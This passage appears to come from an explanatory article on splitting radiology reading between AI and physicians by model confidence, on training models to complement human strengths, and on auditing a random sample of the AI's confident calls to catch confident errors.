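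*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a similar scheme with a finer division of work, proposed by Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the study of 227 radiologists. The AI would read the cases where its confidence is high, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. They would then not see the uncertain predictions that made radiologists' diagnoses worse.

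Developers can also train a model to complement people. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained models to concentrate on cases that people find hard and to request human input on cases the models handle poorly. In tests that included medical diagnosis, people and models together did better than either alone. A hospital that chose a model by its standalone accuracy could overlook one like this, because a model that leaves people the cases they handle well may score lower on its own.

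All of these schemes can fail when the model is confident but wrong. In Farzaneh's test, the AI would have decided 79% of the X-rays without a physician and got roughly 9% of those wrong. Physicians would have got about 16% of the same X-rays wrong, so patients would still have been better off on average. But a new scanner or a different mix of patients could make the AI's confidence misleading, much as newer X-ray machines threw off the thresholds of Google's mammography system in London.

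A hospital could guard against this by sending a random sample of the AI's confident cases to physicians who haven't seen its answer. Checking one in 20 would add only about 4 readings per 100 X-rays. The sample would also give the physicians some ordinary cases to practise on.
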